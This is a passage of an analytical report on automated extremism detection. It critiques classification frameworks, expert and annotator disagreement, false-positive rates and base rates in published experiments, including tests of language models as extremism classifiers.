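Two frameworks from 2026 put more emphasis on safeguards and less on arithmetic than DMET does. Yamout (2026), in *The Digital Persistence of Violent Extremism*, proposes markers to help platforms judge whether people who have formally left violent movements have really moved on. The markers cover symbols, networks, behaviour, aesthetics and context, and platforms are supposed to read them in combination. Yamout excludes non-violent groups, which avoids most of the problems with DMET's lower levels. Yamout also calls for human review before any serious consequence, a right of appeal and a record of false positive rates. The proposed validation, through repeated assessments of prisoners from intake to just before release, has not yet been done.

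The other comes from the Institute of Strategic and International Studies, a Malaysian think tank whose initials have nothing to do with Islamic State. ISIS Malaysia's *Signals of harm* (2026) is written for regulators and police. It has four tiers of risk, each matched with a response:

- Tier 1, passive risk, covers engagement with lawful but concerning content. The response is public education, and perhaps further observation.
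- Tier 2, medium risk, covers extremist ideological content and calls for closer and more regular monitoring.
- Tier 3, high risk, covers operational content linked to terrorism, at which point monitors alert law enforcement.
- Tier 4, critical risk, covers imminent threats and is the only tier that calls for criminal enforcement.

ISIS Malaysia first defines radical content much as DMET does, as content that can move people's thinking and behaviour far from how most of their society sees things. Because this could include lawful dissent, ISIS Malaysia then narrows the term to content that creates readiness for illegal and violent political action. DMET's lower levels have no such fixed requirement. The framework also calls for combining several indicators, considering local culture, and using human reviewers alongside multilingual AI, since Malaysia has more than a hundred indigenous languages.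 Reviewers make adjustments using their judgement rather than numerical weights, which avoids false precision but gives outsiders less to check.

Tier 1 has the same weakness as DMET's level 0. ISIS Malaysia says that people in this tier show no clear evidence of being susceptible to violent extremism, yet it still allows further monitoring of them in case the behaviour recurs. Because the framework is meant for the state, public authorities would do the monitoring, and lawful content would trigger it.

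## How far experts agree on who is extremist

In DMET, as in most systems of its kind, experts set the starting weights and label the examples used as correct answers to train and test the software. When experts disagree about who is extremist, the software reflects one side's opinion.

*Dynamic Matrix of Extremisms and Terrorism (DMET)* describes a trial of its matrix, for which more than 20 extremism researchers and counter-extremism advocates were contacted through personal networks. It gives a "tentative" classification of real groups, but no figures for how often the contacts agreed or how many judged each group.

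The comments they report suggest considerable disagreement. The contacts put QAnon anywhere from level 0 to level 2, which is every level short of terrorism, and incels at level 1 or 2. They saw indicators of both level 2 and level 3 in the Ku Klux Klan and in the Proud Boys, a US far-right group. People who already know the authors probably think more alike than experts in general, so a wider panel might have disagreed more. But QAnon is a loose movement whose followers range from the curious to the violent, so some of the spread may come from experts who agree on the facts but have different followers in mind.

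### The published table

The table covers about 50 groups, and several of its entries are hard to defend. India's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) is at level 1, "fringe", although it had governed the country since 2014. The Traditionalist Worker Party, a US neo-Nazi group that helped organise the 2017 Charlottesville rally, is at level 0, "partisanship", in the same cell as the Tea Party.

This ordering doesn't follow from either of DMET's two ideas of extremism. By distance from the mainstream, the BJP belongs at level 0 and a tiny neo-Nazi party well above it. By violence, which for DMET includes dehumanisation, a critic who thinks that BJP politicians dehumanise Muslims would have to put the party at level 2. Level 1 is a compromise. The table also has neo-Nazi groups at all four levels: the Traditionalist Worker Party at 0, the National Socialist Movement at 1, Combat 18 at 2 and The Base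 at 3. Some of that reflects real differences in how violent they are, but it is hard to imagine a neo-Nazi group that doesn't dehumanise anybody, and dehumanisation should put a group at level 2 or above.

There are similar problems with other ideologies. The Democratic Socialists of America are at level 1, although the matrix gives socialism as an example of level 0. The Peoples Temple is also at level 1, which is for non-violent groups, although its members murdered a US congressman in 1978 and more than 900 people died at its settlement in Guyana. The table lists the Ulster Volunteer Force and the Ulster Defence Association in brackets after the Irish Republican Army, as if they were branches of it, but they were loyalist paramilitaries on the opposite side of the conflict.

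These look like slips that a specialist in each region would have caught, and the authors call the table tentative. But software trained on it would learn to classify a neo-Nazi party's slogans as ordinary politics and the language of India's governing party as extremist. A test that used the same table as its answer key would mark both classifications correct.

### One Nation

Risius and colleagues explain their reasoning most fully for Pauline Hanson's One Nation. They considered the party partisan in Queensland, where it won 10.27% of the 2019 Senate vote, but fringe nationally, where it won about half that share. They did not say how much support a party needs to count as partisan, so the cut-off could be anywhere between roughly 5% and 10%.

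By the same reasoning, One Nation is no longer a fringe party. It won 22.9% of the vote in the 2026 South Australian election, in a state where it had historically been weak, according to ANU Reporter's *Could we see a Pauline Hanson led government in 2028?* SBS's *'The perfect storm'* cites a Newspoll that put the party first in Queensland on 30%. Two national polls in December 2026 had it on 26% and 28%, both ahead of the governing Labor Party, according to The Queenslander's *Labor primary vote crashes as coalition rises in polls* (2026).

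The party could have reached level 0 without changing its message. Jordan McSwiney, a researcher at the University of Canberra, told SBS that the party rose partly because of the cost of living, international crises, a terror attack in Australia and dysfunction in the Liberal-National Coalition. Some new supporters are probably rejecting the other parties more than embracing Hanson's views. Vote share is therefore a rough guide even to what the public considers normal.

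The party's rhetoric suggests yet another level. Risius and colleagues write that Hanson presents immigrants and refugees as existential threats, and their matrix lists uniting against an existential threat as a level 2 indicator. One indicator doesn't settle a level in DMET, but an expert could argue for level 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether they looked at the party's 2019 vote in Queensland, its national vote that year, or the speeches. A platform that still used the 2021 national label would treat a party supported by about a quarter of Australian voters as extremist.

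### Measuring agreement

Percentages exaggerate agreement when extremist posts are rare, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will nearly always agree. Suppose that two experts each label the same 1,000 posts, with these invented results:

| | Expert B: extremist | Expert B: not extremist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: extremist | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Expert A: not extremist | 25 | 925 | 950 |
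| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 950 posts, or 95%. But if each had picked 50 posts at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more people, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also handles missing labels. By a common rule of thumb, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. Krippendorff recommended a stricter threshold of 0.80, or at least 0.66 for tentative conclusions.

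Percent agreement and alpha differ just as widely in real data. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of AI-generated hateful images, two annotators gave the same label to 96.0% of the images, but alpha was only 0.562.

### How often annotators agree on extremism

Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, tested agreement on radical content. They started with posts in English, French and Arabic from Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and 4chan, mostly jihadist or far-right. A contractor with expertise in the subject had already labelled each post on a six-step scale, from no radicalisation through radical views and propaganda to dehumanisation and calls for action against others. A second, five-step scale measured how strongly the post called for action.

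Two trained linguists then labelled 2,624 of the French posts and 921 of the English ones again. One was a practising Muslim of North African background in her late twenties, and the other was a European Catholic in her early forties who described her politics as left-wing. The researchers encouraged them to use their own judgement, so some disagreement was part of the design.

Agreement among the three sets of labels on the radicalisation scale, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50 in French and 0.26 in English. On calls for action it was 0.43 in French and 0.13 in English. The linguists said the English posts were much cruder and more violent than the French ones, which made the scale hard to apply consistently. They were also native French speakers, which may have contributed to the lower agreement in English. The study had only one person of each background, too few to show whether religion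 or politics caused any of the differences.

*Detecting Radical Text over Online Media using Deep Learning* (2019) reports a much higher kappa of 0.796 between two experts on 1,274 texts, but its categories were coarser, which usually raises agreement. For hate speech, *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) found that published kappas ranged from 0.19 to 0.98 and that many studies reported none.

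Agreement often can't be calculated because only one expert labelled the data. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, used a single PhD-level expert for each dataset and lists this as a limitation. Cost is probably one reason, since the relabelling by Riabi and colleagues took twelve person-months and cost €72,000. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) did use three raters, all from the same team, to sort 839 quotations into "centrist", "extremist" and "terrorist". The scheme defined centrists as people with moderate views and had no category for a fierce but law-abiding partisan, so the raters had to call such a person either moderate or extremist.

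A German competition tested the boundary that matters most for mainstream speech, the one between harsh criticism and extremism. *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection* (Felser, Spranger and Siegel, 2025) describes 11,551 tweets from the network of a group considered right-wing extremist. The 88 annotators were students and research assistants in digital forensics, and four of them labelled each tweet. One task was to sort tweets into subversion, illegal agitation against the democratic order, lawful criticism or none of these. Agreement on this task, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.416. This figure overstates the agreement because the organisers calculated it after dropping about a fifth of the tweets, on which no label had a majority.

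Even some of the surviving labels are doubtful. The guidelines defined agitation by crimes such as spreading the propaganda of banned organisations or defacing state symbols. Yet the organisers' example of agitation is a tweet making a complaint common among voters, that EU lawmakers collect 20,000 a month while ordinary people go under and that this is anti-social politics.

Agreement can be somewhat higher when annotators look for individual indicators. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026) had two trained annotators check posts about the 2024 US election for six kinds of hostile rhetoric, including dehumanisation, scapegoating and portraying a group as a threat. The mean kappa across the six was 0.64. However, the researchers had used GPT-5 to pick likely examples, which may have been clearer cases than those in an ordinary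 feed.

Annotators can agree that a post dehumanises people without agreeing that its writer is an extremist. Gerard and colleagues' example of dehumanisation is the claim that immigrants in Springfield were eating people's pets, which Donald Trump made in a presidential debate before winning the election. Their example of scapegoating, a complaint that the United States can't afford healthcare while it sends billions to Israel, is one a left-wing voter might well make. An annotator could label both posts correctly under the guidelines, and a system that treated the labels as evidence of extremism would flag millions of ordinary voters.

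### Do annotators' politics change the labels?

In a September 2025 Pew Research Center survey (*Americans are equally likely to see extremism from each end*), supporters of each US party saw violent extremism as a bigger problem on the other side.

Annotators' politics affect how they label posts, but the measured effects are mostly modest. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections, annotators further to the right were more likely to apply the label "hate speech". The correlation was only about 0.14, where 1 would mean that ideology determined the label. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled comments about Covid vaccination. Their party affiliation affected how they judged what a comment was about, but not how they judged whether the writer was vaccinated or regretted it. Even on what a comment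 was about, Democrats agreed with Republicans as much as with independents, with a kappa of 0.51 in both cases.

Politics mattered more in *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), which studied comments on LGBTQ+ news. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans, and annotators' politics made more difference than their sexual orientation. Models trained separately on each group's labels showed the same pattern, although they disagreed less than the people had.

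None of these three studies asked anyone to label extremism, and the effect could be larger for a word as condemning as "extremist". A panel that leans one way would then wrongly flag one party's supporters more often than the other's for similar language. A mixed panel would help. Training seems to help less than one might hope. For *PoliTok-DE* (2025), a dataset of German political TikToks, the researchers revised their instructions and held repeated discussions with annotators, but agreement on whether a video was intolerant stayed below Krippendorff's minimum.

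### When a false positive is a disputed label

Disagreement among annotators limits how well any classifier can appear to perform. Suppose software copies expert A in the table above perfectly, and a tester marks it against expert B's labels. Its precision and recall would both be 50%. Its false positive rate would be 25 out of 950, or 2.6%, higher than the 1% of the hypothetical software described earlier. Expert A would consider all 25 of those false positives extremist.

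Riabi and colleagues ran almost exactly this test on their French posts. They trained models to predict calls for action and scored them by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and weights all categories equally. A model trained on the contractor's labels scored 65.65 against other labels by the contractor, but 52.57 against the majority vote of all three annotators, even though the contractor was one of the three. A model trained on majority labels scored 56.73 against majority labels. The contractor's labels were easier to learn, probably because they were more uniform, so the highest score may reflect the contractor's consistency more than the correctness of the labels.

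Majority voting hides disagreement among annotators from later users of the data. HateXplain, a widely used dataset, sorts posts into hate speech, offensive and normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators had disagreed on 48.7% of its 15,383 training posts. In the test set, at least one annotator had dissented on 35.5% of the posts whose final label was "normal". If software flags one of those posts, it counts as a false positive, even though at least one annotator had also labelled the post hate speech or offensive.

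Bigger models don't remove the problem. The system in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) won every part of the next German competition by letting nine models vote on each tweet. On attacks against the democratic order it scored 71.6, barely above the previous year's best score of 71, despite more data. Rare categories explain part of this, since the training set had only 143 examples of agitation. But voting corrects mistakes that models make independently, and all nine had learned from the same human labels.

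A tester can separate software errors from annotator errors by counting false positives on posts where all the annotators agreed, since those are much more likely to be caused by the software. Lawful posts that annotators wrongly labelled as extremist are harder to find. If annotators have labelled a lawful complaint about EU salaries as agitation, software that flags it is scored as correct, and the false positive rate leaves out the misflagged citizen.

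## Laboratory experiments on known extremists

Laboratory experiments avoid much of the disagreement among annotators by drawing their examples from sources that few people would deny are extremist, such as a neo-Nazi forum or Islamic State's magazines. The results depend heavily on the comparison group, because it is much easier to tell a neo-Nazi from a film fan than from an angry but law-abiding nationalist.

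### Suspended Twitter accounts

*Predicting online extremism, content adopters, and interaction reciprocity*, an early and unusually large experiment, used 25,538 Twitter accounts that supported Islamic State. Volunteers had reported the accounts, and Twitter suspended them between January and June 2015 after checking the reports. The comparison group was 25,000 users sampled from the accounts' followers. This made the test harder than random Twitter users would have, although some of the followers may have been supporters whom Twitter had not yet caught.

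The researchers described each account by 52 features, such as its number of followers, the time between its tweets and the popularity of the people who retweeted it. None of the features captured what the tweets meant. In a static test, the researchers pooled all six months of data, trained the software on four fifths of the accounts and tested it on the rest. A live system could not train on future data in this way, so they also simulated real-time use by training on the first month or months and testing on the months that followed.

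They measured performance mainly by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The better of their two models was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.87 in the static test. When they trained it on January alone, it reached 0.84 on the later months but found only 68% of the extremist accounts. When they trained it on January to May and tested it on June, it reached 0.93, with a precision of 91% and a recall of 96%. The AUC of logistic regression, a simpler method, fell from 0.74 to 0.60 with more training data.

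Some of the random forest's success may come from the suspensions. The dataset has about 133 tweets for each Islamic State account and about 1,170 for each follower, presumably in part because Twitter had suspended the Islamic State accounts. The number of tweets was also the strongest predictor in the real-time test. The researchers suggest that extremists are more active than other users, but the software may partly have learnt to recognise accounts with short histories. If so, it would also flag ordinary newcomers.

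*Detection of Violent Extremists in Social Media* was a smaller experiment, and its sample favored the classifier more. It compared the handles of 150 suspended accounts related to Islamic State with those of 150 random users, using features such as length and number of different characters. The most precise model had a precision of 96% and a recall of 50%, so it flagged about 75 extremists and 3 other people. If one account in 1,000 were extremist, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2%, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only three false positives.

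### Eleven traits from questionnaires

Later researchers paid more attention to what people write. Lahnala and colleagues looked for traits that extremists of different ideologies share. They gathered 882,042 texts:

- 173,359 posts from Stormfront
- 51,266 posts from three incel forums on Reddit
- 2,685 quotations from two Islamic State magazines
- 63,666 posts by 100 randomly chosen Reddit users
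- 591,066 posts from political subreddits, which are topic forums within Reddit

The researchers classed texts as extremist by their source rather than labelling each post. Their Stormfront sample included the forum's lounge, so some of the supposedly extremist posts were probably small talk.

The researchers compared every text with 89 statements from 12 published psychology questionnaires. Some of these statements express readiness to use violence for one's ethnic group. Others are opinions or admissions that many peaceful people would accept, such as "Capitalism is ruining the world" and "I tend to want others to admire me."

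Respondents normally say how far they agree with each statement. Since the researchers could hardly survey Stormfront, they measured how closely each post resembled each statement. To do this, a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, a and b, line up:

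cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have 0. If a post had the vector (1, 2) and a statement had (2, 1), their similarity would be (2 + 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8. In practice, the vectors have hundreds of entries or more. Lahnala and colleagues split long posts into pieces of 100 words and averaged the scores.

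A weakness of this method is that a post can resemble a statement without agreeing with it. A post that argues against a statement shares much of its vocabulary and may score high. In one error that the researchers report, a post on a forum for "femcels", the female counterpart of incels, scored high on a trait called "cold and calculating", although its writer had said she would take special care to treat people like herself well. The researchers tried measuring agreement more directly but settled on cosine similarity, which performed well for the computing it required. The method does pick up some negation, because statements that refuse violence ended up with opposite weights to statements that accept it.

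Many of the 89 scores rise and fall together. A post that resembles one statement about foreigners, for example, usually resembles the others. Factor analysis explains such patterns with a small number of underlying traits, by treating each score as a weighted sum:

score on a statement = weight 1 × trait 1 + … + weight 11 × trait 11 + error

The researchers kept 11 traits after comparing the results with what random data would produce. They chose a name for each trait by reading the texts and statements most strongly linked to it. The traits are revolutionary attitude, radical and violent intent, social dominance, coldness and calculation, state control, moral detachment, nationalism, dogmatism, anti-capitalism, xenophobia and national self-interest.

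The groups' average scores are mostly plausible. Stormfront scores relatively high on social dominance and nationalism, Islamic State on state control and dogmatism, and the incel forums on coldness and moral detachment. The random Reddit users score low on everything except national self-interest, which appears in 60% of their posts but only 38% of Stormfront's. That gives the trait a diagnostic value of about 0.6, so on its own it is evidence that a post did not come from Stormfront. The highest-scoring posts by ordinary users were complaints about a company moving production abroad and about a trade agreement. A system that treated all 11 traits as signs of extremism would count these complaints against their writers.

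### Ordinary political forums

For the political posts, Lahnala and colleagues randomly chose nine subreddits that Reddit had banned and nine that it had not. The unbanned ones included forums for Canadian politics, gun politics, classical liberals and supporters of Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator. The banned ones had higher scores for violent intent and xenophobia, and the two groups' averages differed significantly on all 11 traits.

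This is encouraging, but with more than half a million posts, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. The banned subreddits named in the paper were all on the right, so the comparison can't fully separate extremism from right-wing subject matter. The researchers comment that some of the political forums show signs of developing extremist tendencies, but don't say whether these include any that Reddit had left open. They set no threshold for calling a post or forum extremist, so there is no false positive rate for groups such as the Sanders supporters.

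### Predicting who will join

The same team tested whether the traits could predict who would join an incel forum. They collected posts from the year before joining for 82 people who had been active in the incel forums for at least 10 of 12 consecutive months. The comparison group was the 100 random Reddit users, for whom "joining" meant posting in any new forum other than an incel one. A logistic regression on the average trait scores had an AUC above 0.6 up to ten months before joining, and about 0.9 three to four months before.

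At an AUC of 0.9, a randomly chosen future incel has a higher score than a randomly chosen other user nine times out of ten, and at 0.6 only six times out of ten. Because AUC always compares one person from each group, it doesn't depend on how common future incels are. That makes it useful for comparing models, but it can't tell a platform how many false alarms to expect. For this we need precision:

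precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the scores of future incels and other users follow bell curves of the same width, a model with an AUC of 0.9 would find about 70% of future incels at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of other users. In the experiment, 82 of the 182 people were future incels, so precision would be about 85%. The table shows how the same model would perform on a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are future incels.

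| False positive rate | Recall | Future incels flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 700 | 99,900 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 30% | 300 | 9,990 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |

Even at the strictest threshold, about ten of every eleven flagged users would be false alarms, and the model would miss 90% of the people it was meant to identify.

This also happened with real data in *Predicting online extremism*, which tried to predict which of the 25,000 followers would retweet Islamic State content. After training on January to May, the random forest reached an AUC of 0.80 for June and found 81% of the retweeters. Its precision was 7%, or about 13 false alarms for every correct prediction. When trained on January alone, it had an AUC of only 0.57 but a precision of 43%. Precision probably fell because fewer followers retweeted such content in June than over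 the five months used to test the January model, which lowered the base rate.

The AUC of 0.9 for future incels may be optimistic. The 100 random users posted most often in forums about films, policing, American football, weight loss and general questions. A lonely man who complains about dating but never joins an incel forum would be harder to distinguish from a future incel, and the sample probably contained few such men. The researchers also counted only committed members as incels, which excluded people who visited for a week and lost interest.

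Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *The Radicalization Pipeline*, used a closer comparison group. They compared 195 of the most active members of r/incels, a subreddit banned in 2017, with 293,098 users who never took part in it but had commented in subreddits that those members used before joining. Their models used the toxicity of a user's comments and of the surrounding discussion, the number of earlier commenters in the thread, the user's activity level and any incel vocabulary. They report that a random forest identified future members with high accuracy, and that activity was among the less useful predictors.

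Bertani and colleagues tested their models on equal numbers of future members and other users, but their full data had about 1,500 other users for every future member. On the full data, a model with the 70% recall and 10% false positive rate of the earlier example would flag about 137 future members and 29,310 other people. Bertani and colleagues suggest that such features could support early interventions with users at risk. With more than 200 mistakes for every correct flag, an intervention would have to be harmless to people flagged by mistake, such as a link to a support service.

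### Decoding in-group language

Extremist forums also develop vocabulary that outsiders misread, which is a further problem for software. *IYKYK* collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront and an incel forum, and tested eight language models on six tasks. For the vocabulary tasks, a statistical method picked 3,050 candidate words from each forum, and one expert per forum decided which were in-group language. The experts accepted 1,401 words from the incel forum and 399 from Stormfront, and the rejected words served as the comparison group.

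Seven of the models followed written instructions. Their tasks were to classify words as in-group language or not, and to find in-group words in a post. The researchers scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On the first task, the best score was 80.0% for the incel forum and 64.4% for Stormfront. Many incel terms are easy to recognise because they combine a few familiar parts. Without those terms, the best score for the incel forum was 71.0%.

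Prompts with full instructions, which named the forum and its ideology and gave examples of what to include, raised the best F1 scores by about ten points compared with prompts that gave only a definition of in-group language. Adding posts that contained the word being classified raised recall for most models but lowered precision. The researchers suspect that naming the posts' source made the models more likely to label any word in them as in-group language. A moderation system that tells a model which groups a user belongs to could create the same bias.

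Example posts were more useful when a model had to explain what a word meant. It correctly defined 44.7% of words from the incel forum without example posts and 90.3% with ten. For Stormfront, whose language relies more on acronyms and symbols, it correctly defined 73.5% with ten posts. The posts could also mislead the model when all ten used a word literally, because they gave no evidence of its coded meaning.

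The eighth model was an older type that sorts texts into categories. The researchers first trained it further on unlabelled text from the relevant field, about nine million posts from each forum, a step called domain adaptation. They then trained and tested it on the posts that Riabi and colleagues had labelled. On the English posts, adaptation on incel posts raised macro-F1 from 64.6 to 68.1 for calls for action, and adaptation on both forums raised it from 56.4 to 60.0 for the level of radicalisation. The largest gain was 5.2 points, when the model also learnt to predict each post's ideology.

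The extra training helped even though the labelled posts were mostly jihadist or far-right, so some of what the model learnt from incel text seems to carry over to other ideologies. The extra text was mainly English, and it did not consistently improve results in French, where some scores fell by several points. Gains on the sixth task, hate speech, were about one point.

None of these tests measured how often the models would misclassify people outside the forums. The experts had instructions to include borderline cases and words that had started in a community but since spread into wider use. That is sensible for a dictionary of the forum, but on an open platform some of these words would be weak evidence of extremism, because a teenager who had picked up a few of them from videos would match the list as well as a forum member would.

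### Language models as judges

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research*, tested whether general chat models could replace specially trained classifiers. They collected tweets on one day in May 2023 using search terms associated with the far right or the far left, and agreed on labels for 542 of them. The non-extremist tweets contained the same search terms and also dealt with subjects such as politics or race, so they were much harder to tell apart from extremist tweets than random users' tweets would be. The study compared BERT, an older language model trained on labelled tweets, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which received only a prompt.

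The experiment used four prompts, from a bare question to a detailed definition of extremism. With the bare question, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 25 of 41 non-extremist tweets that contained far-right terms. With a better prompt, which gave a one-sentence definition and told the model to act as a politically neutral expert, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10 of the 41 and missed none of the 59 extremist tweets. On the tweets with far-left terms, the same model and prompt wrongly flagged none of the 34 non-extremist tweets but missed 20 of the 66 extremist ones.

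This is not clear evidence of political bias, because the two sets of tweets were not equivalent. The far-right search terms were almost all ethnic slurs, while the far-left ones were political phrases such as "animal liberation" and "economic injustice". A tweet with a far-left term could also come from a right-winger attacking the left. The experiment does show that GPT-4 was sensitive to racial language. It labelled a tweet extremist for discussing how people use two racial insults, although the writer wasn't insulting anyone.

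The best GPT models roughly tied with BERT in Dong and colleagues' figures, although the paper concludes that GPT did better. On the far-right terms, the best GPT model had an F1 of 0.92 and BERT averaged 0.93. On the far-left terms, both scored about 0.90. These scores are also less impressive than they look, because most of the test tweets were extremist. A program that flagged every tweet would have scored 0.74 on the far-right terms and 0.80 on the far-left ones. GPT-4 did hardly better than that on the far-left terms with the neutral-expert prompt, scoring 0.82. The main advantage of the GPT models was that they didn't need labeled training data.

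The team also defined extremism broadly, including misinformation and hostility towards people for their political affiliation as well as incitement and the glorification of violence. In a second test, they sorted 70 of the extremist tweets with far-left terms into categories, which could overlap. One was classed as a direct threat, eight as glorifying violence and 65 as prejudice and hostility.

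Dong and colleagues labelled as extremist a tweet complaining that Democrats take citizens' guns, demonise the police and shelter illegal immigrants. Given the detailed definition, GPT-4 classified it as policy criticism, not extremism, which they counted as an error. They also faulted GPT-4 for classifying as non-extremist a tweet that called its readers racists and mocked Donald Trump's supporters. Under a definition that requires support for violence, GPT-4 would have been right about both tweets, and the researchers' labels would have been false positives.

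### Searching ordinary text

Both GPT models are now several generations old. In August 2026, *Beyond the pale* tested four newer models on ordinary text, where extremist material is rare. The models each classified the same random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection used to train language models. They used three definitions of extremism, one each from the British government and the scholars J. M. Berger and Alex Schmid, and a combined prompt for documents that met any of the three.

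The combined prompt should flag at least as many documents as any single definition, but Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 under Berger's definition and only 1,262 under the combined prompt. GPT-4o mini then rechecked every flagged document.

| Model | Flagged with the combined prompt | Confirmed by GPT-4o mini | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 1,262 | 280 | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 986 | 274 | 28% |
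| Qwen 3.5 (27 billion) | 526 | 241 | 46% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 390 | 217 | 56% |

The two newer models are less than half the size of the older ones, yet GPT-4o mini rejected a much smaller share of the documents they flagged. The number of documents GPT-4o mini confirmed varied much less between models than the number flagged, so most of the difference in flagging came from false alarms. This assumes that GPT-4o mini's judgments were correct. To test that, the researchers had a specialist in extremist speech read 30 documents that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had flagged, ten for each definition.

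Only ten of the 30 texts were extremist, nine right-wing and one left-wing. Six contained hate speech without any extremist narrative, four were news articles, and four were highly partisan or violent but fell short of extremism. Another four were political discussions from outside Europe and the English-speaking world, which the specialist couldn't classify without knowing more about the local context. One tried to make extreme ideas seem mainstream, and the last was a harmless text arguing against extremism and polarisation. The British definition did best, with five out of ten correct, but the samples are too small to rank the definitions.

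If the same proportions hold for all 217 documents that Gemma 4 flagged and GPT-4o mini confirmed, about 145 were not clearly extremist. Out of almost 200,000 harmless documents, that is a false positive rate of roughly 0.07%, far lower than the 1% of the hypothetical software described earlier. But only about one in three of the 217 documents was clearly extremist, because the full set contained so few extremist documents.

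The published estimate of one document in 2,000 also includes hate speech. The same reasoning gives about one in 2,800 for extremist texts alone. Both figures are lower bounds. The specialist found no jihadist propaganda, perhaps because platforms remove it more thoroughly or because Dolma's sources contained little of it.

### How much the comparison group matters

Accuracy looks higher when the comparison group is easy to tell apart. Comparing the experiments' headline figures is weak evidence for this because the experiments differ in so many other ways, but some changed the comparison and kept most other things the same. In *IYKYK*, leaving out the easily recognised words lowered the best model's score by nine points. In *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, which included quotations from politicians, the software recognised 97% of terrorist quotations but only 81% of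 extremist ones.

In the clearest case, Dong and colleagues trained and tested BERT on tweets with far-right terms, and its F1 reached about 0.90. When they trained it on tweets with far-left terms and tested it on the far-right ones, it scored between 0.66 and 0.77, while flagging every tweet would have scored 0.74. When they trained it on the far-right tweets and tested it on the far-left ones, it never scored above 0.78, while flagging every tweet would have scored 0.80. BERT had apparently learnt what hostile tweets about particular subjects sound like, and little about extremism in general.

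A tool also looks more accurate than it is when researchers test it on the texts they built it from. In *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence*, Wright, Lane and Shults (2026) say this happened with the violence risk index that Ebner and colleagues used, because its designers derived indicators from a set of manifestos and then tested it on the same manifestos. They also object that the designers never published the rate of the false positives they removed by hand. Wright and colleagues are not neutral, since they promote a rival method and all three list an affiliation with CulturePulse, a company that collected some of their data.

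Wright and colleagues' own method estimates identity fusion from a person's writing or speech. They tested it on new data, which is an improvement. Among people in Britain and Singapore who described religious experiences or church services, its estimates correlated at 0.31 to 0.55 with the results of a standard questionnaire. Wright and colleagues propose using such scores to pick out the social media users who most need attention. But the people in this test were ordinary Christians, and the study doesn't report how many of them scored as high as the writers of violent manifestos. A devout person can feel at one with a church without being dangerous, so a platform would need to know that number before using the method.

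## Laboratory tests on mainstream political speech

Most experiments so far have compared extremists with people who weren't talking about politics. Politicians, campaigners and their supporters are harder to tell apart from extremists because they argue about the same things.

### Sources of confusion

Extremists tend to recruit on subjects that many voters already care about, such as immigration, crime or foreign wars. A classifier trained on their posts learns these subjects along with the hostility. In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026), a simple word-based model for predicting a speaker's party would assign a Social Democrat who mentioned "immigration" to a right-wing party, even if the speech favoured immigration. A model trained to find extremists could make the same mistake. Extremist and mainstream grievances also overlap. For example,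 the 11-trait model gave high scores to ordinary complaints about trade.

People who criticise extremists also repeat their words. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) distinguishes between using a phrase and mentioning it. If a mayor writes that a man shouted "go back where you came from" at a constituent, the man used the slogan and the mayor only mentioned it. Software that reacts mainly to the slogan will flag both. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, cites earlier tests in which hate speech models flagged replies to hate speech and posts that only mentioned a minority.

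Satire causes a similar error, since a satirist writes in the voice of the person being mocked. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism proposes irony as an indicator of implicit extremist content, so a sarcastic post by an opponent of extremism could be flagged both for the views it imitates and for its irony. None of the experiments below tested satire separately.

Phrases and ideas also pass from the fringe into ordinary politics. *Everyday Extremism & Artificial Intelligence* (Askanius, Filiou and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for an EU-funded project, describes "everyday extremism", in which extremist narratives become a normal part of familiar conversation, even if no extremist group is involved. The handbook's main concern is that platforms miss such speech because it is coded and ambiguous. But catching more of it would also mean flagging many people who do not support violence.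 A 2019 dispute over how Twitter handled white supremacist content raised the same difficulty.

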